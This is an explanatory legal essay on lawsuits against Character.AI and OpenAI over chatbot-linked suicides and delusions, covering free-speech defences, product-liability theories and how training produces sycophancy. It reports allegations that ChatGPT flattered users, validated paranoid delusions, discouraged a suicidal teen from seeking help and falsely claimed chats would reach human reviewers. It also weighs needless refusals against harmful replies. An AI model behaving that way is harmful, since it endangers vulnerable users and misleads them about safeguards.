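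### The free speech dispute

If chatbot output is protected speech, most claims over it would probably fail, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an essay from AEI, a Washington think tank. The plaintiff would have to show incitement, meaning words intended to produce imminent unlawful action and likely to do so, and almost nothing a chatbot writes to a lonely teenager would meet that test.

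The companies can draw on a long line of cases, including *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the 1991 mushroom guide case. The Ninth Circuit rejected strict liability for the book's contents, partly because the threat of it could discourage people from sharing ideas, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But the judges distinguished aviation charts as products, comparing them to a compass rather than a book about how to use one, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

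Conway applied a similar rule about ideas without citing *Winter*. That case helps chatbot makers against strict liability claims, but much less against negligence claims. Putnam was selling a book that somebody else had written, while Character Technologies built the system that wrote the words and could test it before release.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, compares chatbots with controversial music and violent video games. The Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference* reports that he gave the example of Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's records. AEI makes a similar argument from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. In that 2011 decision, the Supreme Court protected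 video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, all of which Character.AI's role-play also has.

Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone and could not know who was listening, whereas the Daenerys character replied to one boy's messages after he had told it about his life. But people also tailor what they say in ordinary conversation, and the First Amendment still covers it. The difference matters more for negligence, because a company whose product receives a user's messages has a better chance than a record company of noticing that he is in danger.

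A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not necessarily end a case, either. In 2019 the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. But Carter knew what she was urging him to do, and a plaintiff suing a chatbot maker would struggle to find anyone at the company with similar knowledge.

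#### Listeners and speakers

Garcia argued that there was no speaker at all. In her view, as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reported, the First Amendment does not protect text that a machine predicts. The scholar Mackenzie Austin argues along the same lines that a chatbot doesn't understand what it is expressing when it produces the words. Garcia even cited a case about a talking cat. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts how an appeal court refused to hear a claim about the free speech of Blackie, whose owners exhibited him, because a cat is not a person. (The judges added that Blackie could speak for himself.)

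Conway also cited the cat case and agreed that a chatbot has no constitutional rights. But that does not answer the companies' best argument, which concerns the rights of readers. The First Amendment also protects a right to receive information, and readers can find meaning in a text whatever produced it. Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

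She did not adopt Garcia's intent test. She agreed with the defendants that courts consider a person's intended message when judging conduct, such as burning a flag, but not normally when judging words. Yet she thought words must still be expressive to count as speech, and she wanted the defendants to explain how Character.AI's output resembles a game or a film, not just assert that it does. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) replied that putting words together is the essence of speech, whatever the technology.

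FIRE has the stronger argument on this point. A rule that generated text expresses nothing would cause problems well beyond cases about children. A state could order chatbots not to criticize its governor, and users would have no free speech objection. Barthold (2026) raises this concern in *AI and the First Amendment*, arguing that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what a model may tell people. The rule is also hard to reconcile with libel suits, since a false sentence can damage a reputation only if readers take it to mean something.

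#### *Moody v. NetChoice*

Both sides cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority wrote that gathering other people's posts into a single "speech product" is itself expressive. Chatbot makers can argue that producing new words must therefore be speech too.

Conway relied instead on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett agreed that an algorithm carries out a human choice when a company writes it to remove posts supporting a particular view. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and questioned whether any human has chosen to exclude a message if a language model determines which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second situation.

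Barrett's question offers limited support for such an important point, because she was writing only for herself and was discussing which posts a platform removes, not text that a model generates. The answer to her question also differs for different parts of a chatbot. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the last sentence Sewell read, but people there may well have chosen to make the characters affectionate, which is the kind of choice companies make in post-training.

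This creates a difficulty for both sides. Evidence that engineers deliberately made a character warm and possessive strengthens a plaintiff's design claim, but it also makes it easier for the company to call that personality its own expression. A company that says nobody controls what its model will write weakens its claim to be a speaker, and plaintiffs can ask why it released the model to children.

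Plaintiffs can avoid much of the problem by focusing on features outside the conversation. Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* criticizes Conway's treatment of speech but supports her product ruling, because it sidesteps the First Amendment by excluding ideas and expressions. Age checks, parental controls and an alert to a human reviewer would fit within that ruling. Claims about how a character talks would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense. Gonzalez Rogers had already held that the First Amendment protects Snap's choice of when to send its own notifications, and a character's tone is closer to speech than the timing of a notification.

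#### Rulings and arguments since the Garcia order

People have also sued for libel over AI-generated text. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The ABA Journal reported that the journalist who received the false text had seen warnings about errors, learned within about an hour and a half that it was untrue, and never published it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a libel suit over statements by Google's AI. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge identified several new legal questions in the case but put off answering them.

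Litigants in injury suits have returned to the arguments that the Garcia settlement left unresolved. In May 2026 Google asked a federal court in California to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In Florida, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI moved to dismiss her case in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known his plans, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case is in a different federal district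 of Florida from Garcia's, and the judge there is free to disagree with Conway.

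## From August 2025: the suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, whereas Character.AI's users came to it for invented companions. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Megan Garcia, prepared the suit with the law firm Edelson PC and drew heavily on its own work against Character.AI. Edelson now runs the case alone.

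### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents say Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and then came to confide in it. In late autumn 2024 he asked it whether he had a mental illness and wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the version of Adam that Adam showed him. From January 2025, the parents allege, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. When Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that somebody would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. The parents' lawyers picked these passages from thousands of chats, and a jury would see more of them.

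The Raines' amended complaint, filed in October 2025, focuses on two changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI told it to help users who raised the subject feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", though the rules still barred it from encouraging self-harm. Five days later OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and ten times as many of his messages contained self-harm language.

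The Raines attribute that rise to the February change. The timing can't prove this, because a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules. The complaint also calls the change a "reprogramming", but OpenAI changed a written rule that guides post-training, not program code. The family would therefore need evidence that the model behaved differently afterwards, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

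There are seven causes of action:

1. strict product liability for a design defect
2. strict product liability for failure to warn
3. negligence in design
4. negligent failure to warn
5. breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice
6. wrongful death, which compensates the parents for their own loss
7. a survival action, which continues the claim Adam could have brought himself

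The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors. The employees and investors, who are still unnamed, allegedly pushed for an early release. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

Much of the Raines' case depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. In the California social media cases, Judge Kuhl threw out two negligence claims along with the strict liability ones because they too relied on product law. The Raines' two negligence claims concern a defective design or a missing warning, and the family has no general negligence claim like the one Kuhl allowed. A judge who followed her could reject both, along with the family's two strict liability claims. The case would probably continue, since California judges usually let plaintiffs rewrite a claim that fails for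 this sort of reason, but the family would lose the advantages of strict liability.

#### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that Adam had misused the product. OpenAI's terms of use forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and forbid all users to seek help with self-harm or to get around the safety measures. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

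The misuse argument looks weak. A maker has to design for the uses it can reasonably foresee, including forbidden ones, and OpenAI had written rules for these conversations, so it can hardly call them unforeseeable. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, which could include the terms of use.

The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that the chatbot did more than encourage him. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation continued. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

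OpenAI's best argument is that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts, because his parents must prove that the design was a substantial factor in his death. In their own complaint, they allege that he wrote about suicide in late 2024, after the May 2024 change but before the February 2025 one.

### The suits that followed

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders. The lawyers summarized all seven suits, together with *Raine*, in a petition to bring the cases before one judge. A copy accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).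 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, fairly describes the petition as partisan.

Only two of those eight cases, *Raine* and *Lacey*, involve a minor. In the social media litigation, the design claims that survived best against Instagram and TikTok were about age checks and parental controls, which operate outside the content. Those features would not have helped a man of 48, so most of the ChatGPT plaintiffs have to argue about how the model talks, where a free speech defence is strongest.

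The families in the four November death cases also allege negligence per se, based on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Shamblin's parents also cite manslaughter. It will be hard to show that a company acted deliberately when its staff never saw the conversation.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT had told Joshua Enneking that if he described imminent plans, the chat would go to people who could send the police. On the day he died, he spent hours describing them. His lawyers allege that no such review system existed and nobody came. If the chat logs confirm this, his mother has a simpler claim than most, because she can point to a false statement about the product's safety features without having to show that the model was too warm or agreeable.

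Later suits covered a wider range of injuries:

- The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach", as Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reported.
- A pastor blames its medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, for his delay in seeking care before a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
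- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that it encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt, as Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reported.

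The claims over drugs and medicine are easy to understand but harder to argue legally, because they are largely about wrong information. OpenAI can therefore rely on *Winter*, the mushroom guide case, at least against strict liability.

People who never used ChatGPT have also sued. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and relatives have sued over the Florida State University shooting. Another suit came from a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before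 she sued.

Plaintiffs have also sued companies other than OpenAI. Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, is still defending itself against the California father's suit over his son's suicide. One of the suits over the Greenwich deaths described below also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner.

### The alleged defects and their social media counterparts

In almost the same words as the Raine complaint, the petition lists five features that allegedly made users dependent on ChatGPT. The table pairs each with the closest feature in the social media cases.

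| Alleged defect in ChatGPT | Closest social media feature | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory of intimate details | TikTok's record of how long a user spends on each video | TikTok uses its record to choose videos that other people made. ChatGPT uses what the user confided to write its replies. |
| Human-like mannerisms that convey empathy | None | A social media app connects users to real people and has less need to imitate one. |
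| Sycophancy | Likes, which Instagram allegedly saves up before notifying the user | Likes come from other people and arrive unpredictably. ChatGPT generates the approval itself, and can direct it at a delusion. |
| Prompting the user for further turns | Endless feed and autoplay | A video feed can run on while the user does nothing. A chatbot stops until the user replies. |
| Availability at all hours | No blocks at night or in school hours | The social media plaintiffs stress compulsive use and lost sleep. The ChatGPT plaintiffs fear that the software replaces other people. |

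Sycophancy may resemble a beauty filter more closely than it resembles likes, the more obvious comparison. In both sycophancy and filters, the company's own software shows users a flattering version of themselves, and the alleged injury can occur even if no one else sees that version. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the claim about filters to proceed despite defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. OpenAI would answer that sycophancy consists of words, unlike a filter's changes to a picture.

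That answer applies to much of the list. An endless feed is a way of delivering posts, and Kuhl could compare it to the paper and binding of a book. Sycophancy, human mannerisms and closing questions are all part of the text a user reads, so OpenAI can't remove them without changing what ChatGPT writes. A nightly limit for teenagers, however, wouldn't change the text at all. Memory falls in between, because OpenAI could delete it without changing any rules about tone, but the replies would become less personal.

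The companies' motives differ too. A social media company sells advertising, so it earns more when a user scrolls for longer. ChatGPT carried no advertising in the period covered by the first suits. Adam Raine paid a flat subscription, so his extra messages brought in no more revenue and used more of OpenAI's computing power. The Raines argue that OpenAI had another motive, because emotional reliance would help it dominate the market, and they note that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. A company can want growth more than revenue from each message. But investors had many reasons to value OpenAI highly, and the plaintiffs will need internal documents to connect the valuation to the model's warmth.

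### Twelve cases before one judge

In a petition of 14 November 2025, the lawyers asked for a single judge to handle eight cases. They argued that all eight concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and that separate judges would each have to hear the same First Amendment arguments and witnesses. They expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts, and were investigating dozens of other potential claims.

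Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and added four later cases, for a total of twelve. He recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which sued for the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. Jay Edelson's firm represented both opponents. The order doesn't give either side's reasons. The Raines had sued first and probably didn't want to lose their lead over the other plaintiffs, and OpenAI probably preferred one set of rulings to a quick trial of a case about a 16-year-old.

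Murphy also stayed (paused) all twelve cases until the court system assigned a permanent judge. During the stay, OpenAI could not file a demurrer and neither side could file motions about discovery, but both still had to negotiate over documents they had already requested. The stay gave OpenAI much of what it had wanted from a separate motion, and Murphy cancelled the 19 February hearing on that motion as unnecessary.

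### *Lyons v. OpenAI*

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, sued in federal court on 29 December. She makes the same kinds of claim as the bank and alleges that over hundreds of hours GPT-4o confirmed his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

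In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The doctrine allows a federal judge, in exceptional circumstances, to defer to a state case on the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg denied the request on 13 April. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "repeatedly misstate[d] the law" by suggesting he had to defer.

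His main reason was that the two cases might properly end differently. *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, from Courthouse News, explained that the bank has to show that ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death, while Lyons has to show that it caused Soelberg's suicide. Failure to warn depends on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about, and a company might know that its chatbot could lead users to harm themselves without knowing that it could lead them to attack others. OpenAI can also blame Soelberg more easily in his mother's case than in his own.

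Seeborg did not rule on the merits, but because of his ruling two courts may now decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. A federal judge applying state law has to predict what the state's highest court would do, and until an appeals court gives guidance, Seeborg and the San Francisco judge could reach opposite answers. Lyons has framed her claim to fit the consumer expectations test, alleging in her complaint that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions".

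### The position in December 2026

By 1 December 2026, the California ChatGPT cases had grown from twelve to 33, and Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing them, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints and suits by eight states in one week of October.

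More than a year after the Raines sued, none of the allegations about ChatGPT in these cases has been tested at trial, and no court is known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. There are also no reports of a ruling on a demurrer in San Francisco, a ruling on the merits in *Lyons*, or a trial date in either court.

The two sides disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's court filings call it "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California rulings that support OpenAI's position include Kuhl's and the March 2023 decision in *Jacobs v. Meta*, in which a state judge decided that Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". The plaintiffs can answer with the argument that won them coordination, that OpenAI supplied the same version of GPT-4o to all of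 them. If so, ChatGPT looks more like a mass-produced good than a service tailored to each customer.

The newest cases may weaken that argument. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so his father's suit can't rest on that model alone. The suit also comes unusually close to a complaint about ideas. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT turned their chats to philosophy without being asked, and persuaded him that death would free him from a life of suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father says the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A bookshop would not be liable for selling a teenager the Stoics. To distinguish ChatGPT from a bookshop,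 the family will have to rely on the allegations that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias wrote that he was thinking of suicide, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death.

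## How a court would test a trained model for a design defect

Even if a court follows Judge Conway in treating a chatbot app as a product, and rejects OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service, the plaintiff still has to identify a defect in the design. Anyone could see that Ray Barker's loader had no outriggers, but nobody can point to the part of ChatGPT that flatters people. OpenAI's engineers chose some of ChatGPT's features directly, but much of its behaviour emerged from training.

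### What a developer designs

The easier claims concern features that a developer can change without retraining the model, such as age checks, session limits, memory of past chats and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything). In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt can plausibly count as design. A plaintiff could object, for example, to an instruction to put great weight on pleasing the user.

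Crisis detection also belongs in this group. The detector may be a trained model that makes mistakes, but people decide whether to install it, how sensitive to make it, and whether an alarm ends the chat or alerts a human reviewer. A plaintiff can treat a missing detector much like a missing roll bar, by estimating what it would have cost and asking whether it would have prevented the injury. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, argues that safeguards users can easily get around are an unreasonable design if sturdier ones were feasible.

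Claims about the model's weights are harder. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model continues a text, and nobody sets them by hand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts them in post-training. After training the model on sample answers, OpenAI has it answer prompts, scores the answers using several reward signals, and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. The company says its choice and weighting of these signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training".

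### How training on approval produces sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the people who rate answers. When a user is wrong about something, some raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies raters will prefer. If raters often favour agreement, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score, whether or not the user is right. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, and it agrees with users more often.

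Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of the last step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.) In an idealized version, the new probability of each reply is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model originally goes along with a false belief 30% of the time, and replies that agree score high enough for the formula to triple their weight relative to corrections. After training, the model will agree about 56% of the time, although nobody asked for flattery. If it had originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to just 3%. The danger is therefore greatest where the original model was unsure. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly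 favoured agreement on some prompts, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

A thumbs-up button makes the conflict worse, because the person rating the reply is the person it flatters.

But approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One benchmark measured how much the models' advice validated users and avoided unwelcome guidance. One model, SmolLM3, scored 41% after learning to predict text, 77% after training on example answers, and 74% after training on preferences. Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

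This result weakens a claim that a company made its model sycophantic by seeking users' approval. But the company would also find it harder to blame its users' tastes, since the developer chose the example answers. The models studied were much smaller than ChatGPT's, and the study can't show what ratings from hundreds of millions of users did to GPT-4o.

### Whether anyone chose the sentence

Developers can reply that no engineer chose the words a plaintiff complains about. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) summarizes their position that a particular output doesn't trace back to any "specific, pinpointable programming" and so may not fit a test based on alternative designs.

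Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, and can work out how often the same number will come up five times in a row. A model's developer similarly shapes the odds of its outputs through training. Hilbert would hold developers responsible for the kinds of harm they could foresee, and would divide responsibility among everyone who set the model's goal, trained it, deployed it, prompted it or failed to respond once it caused harm.

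Hilbert's answer fits design defect law well, because the law has never required more than the choice of a design that makes an accident more likely. The makers of Barker's loader made such a choice, although they didn't choose for lumber to fall on him either.

Other scholars also count training as design. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that a plaintiff could base a product claim on how a developer cleaned its training data or tested its model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls post-training a "substantive, value-laden" intervention, rather than a filter on a neutral core. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, treats sycophancy and human-like manners as design features. It says that developers intended only some of these features, and that others emerged because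 developers did too little about foreseeable risks.

Ramakrishnan's objection is more careful than the developers' reply. He writes that an automated search finds the model's weights in the first and largest stage of training, so they are "discovered rather than designed". If a developer writes a faultless system prompt but misses a dangerous tendency because it tested the model too little, jurors who have to weigh "an alternative design" will be answering the wrong question. The company's failure was to release the model without enough testing. The same problem arises if a human reviewer overlooks an alarm. Ramakrishnan would rather ask the jury whether the company took reasonable care, which is the ordinary negligence question.

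A plaintiff can usually bring both a design defect claim and a negligence claim, but Ramakrishnan warns that a weak design claim can damage the negligence claim. He cites a California case about the Chevrolet Blazer, in which an appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing the car and also find that the design was not defective.

His objection is strong for the first stage of training, when a model learns from much of the internet. It is weaker for post-training, when the developer comes close to designing the model in the ordinary sense by deciding which qualities to reward and comparing candidate versions before choosing one.

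The lawyers Litle, Morris and Das (2026) go further than Hilbert in *When the Tool Breaks*. They would treat using a text-generating model for legal research as a defect in itself if a feasible alternative would never invent a case. This wouldn't help the families suing OpenAI much, because nobody can offer an open-ended chatbot that never writes a harmful sentence. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* makes an argument the families could use more easily. It discusses Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, which raises the question of whether ChatGPT practised law without a licence. The paper blames the lack of a built-in refusal, not a stray error. A family could similarly say that ChatGPT should have had a firm limit on conversations about suicide.

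### One bad reply as a manufacturing defect

A plaintiff might instead argue that a single terrible reply was a manufacturing defect. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic reply departs from what the company intended, much as a cracked bolt departs from a blueprint. If this argument worked, the plaintiff would not have to propose a better design, and careful testing would be no defence.

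A harmful chatbot reply probably doesn't count as a manufacturing defect. A cracked bolt affects one machine, but everyone using a particular version of ChatGPT gets replies from the same weights. Replies differ because users write different things and because the software picks words partly at random, so the model could always have produced the harmful one. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, is also much less exact than a drawing of a bolt. A server fault that switched off crisis detection for some users would be a better example of a manufacturing defect.

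Ramakrishnan offers a more promising alternative. Many states already let a jury infer that a product was defective from an obvious malfunction, and he would extend this rule to negligence claims. If a model encouraged a user to commit suicide, or confirmed a user's plainly delusional belief that his family wanted to murder him, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He thinks this would help plaintiffs because many independent experts used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

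The rule would suit Emily Lyons's allegations about Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions. It would be less useful to someone who became dependent on ChatGPT over many months of mild flattery in which no single message looked like a malfunction.

### What users expect

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, without help from experts. OpenAI could argue that a language model is too complicated for people to judge this way.

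Much depends on which behaviour the plaintiff complains about. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged their son not to leave a sign that might have led someone to stop him. Jurors can decide that people expect better from a homework helper without understanding reward signals. A complaint about general agreeableness would be weaker, because many users know that chatbots flatter them. An awkward consequence of the test is that sycophancy violates people's expectations less as it becomes better known.

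The test also works poorly for victims who never used the product. Ramakrishnan describes a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker after someone made a weapon from its product. The injured plaintiff couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could make the same mistake over Suzanne Adams's death by asking what her son expected from ChatGPT.

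### Weighing risks against benefits

The risk-utility test doesn't have these problems, but it requires much more evidence. California's standard instruction tells jurors to consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. One disadvantage of making a chatbot more cautious about suicide is that it will also turn away more people with a good reason to ask, such as a novelist, a nurse or a widow who wants to talk about her grief.

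The following example compares two versions of a chatbot. All the figures are invented.

| Per month | Version A (released) | Version B (alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a user in crisis | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of harmful replies in those conversations | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harmful replies | 2,000 | 500 |
| Conversations that only resemble a crisis | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Rate of needless refusals in those conversations | 1% | 6% |
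| Needless refusals | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Extra cost to the company | None | $600,000 |

Version B avoids 1,500 harmful replies a month and adds 45,000 needless refusals. If one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to a death, and jurors value preventing a death at $10 million, Version B prevents an average of 1.5 deaths a month, a benefit of $15 million. Subtracting the $600,000 cost leaves $14.4 million to weigh against the extra refusals, or $320 per refusal.

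If a needless refusal merely annoys people and sends them to a search engine, jurors might value the harm at $5. The extra refusals would then cost $225,000, and Version A would clearly be defective. But some of the people Version B turns away may be lonely or grieving, and may not look for help anywhere else. If one needless refusal in 10,000 led to a death, Version B would cause 4.5 deaths a month while preventing 1.5. The two versions break even when about one needless refusal in 31,000 leads to a death.

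The answer also depends on how often harmful replies lead to deaths. If one harmful reply in 50,000 led to a death, instead of one in 1,000, Version B's benefit would be worth $300,000, half its cost to the company, even if refusals did no harm.

Both of these rates would be very hard to measure, so it matters who has to prove them. California shifts the burden of proof to the maker, so uncertainty about refusals would hurt the maker there. In Texas it would hurt the family, because the burden stays with them.

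A plaintiff's lawyer also wouldn't have to choose Version B. A better alternative might keep talking to someone in distress, refuse only to discuss methods of self-harm, and alert a human reviewer. OpenAI could defend its May 2024 instruction never to end a conversation about self-harm by saying that a refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. That would be a reasonable argument against ending every such conversation, but not against calling for human help while the conversation continues.

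### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI produced a real comparison between two versions of a model. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account, flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

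OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

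OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured this. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, which it later called "the wrong call", because its other tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried the model liked it.

The episode is good evidence that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible, since OpenAI already had one and could restore it in a day. It also undermines the argument that nobody chooses how a model behaves. The company changed what it rewarded, the model became more sycophantic, and the company then went back to the earlier weights. The testers' ignored warnings would help a negligence claim even more than a design claim.

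But the rollback is of limited help to most of the families. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o, which it called "more balanced", but his parents say that GPT-4o was already defective before the update. The rollback shows that the update was worse than the version before it, but it doesn't show that the earlier version was safe. The Greenwich deaths came more than three months after the rollback.

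OpenAI's account also lacks the numbers needed for a risk-utility comparison. It doesn't include the rate of harmful replies in crisis conversations for either version, or a measure of what users lost when the other improvements disappeared. The company called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes.

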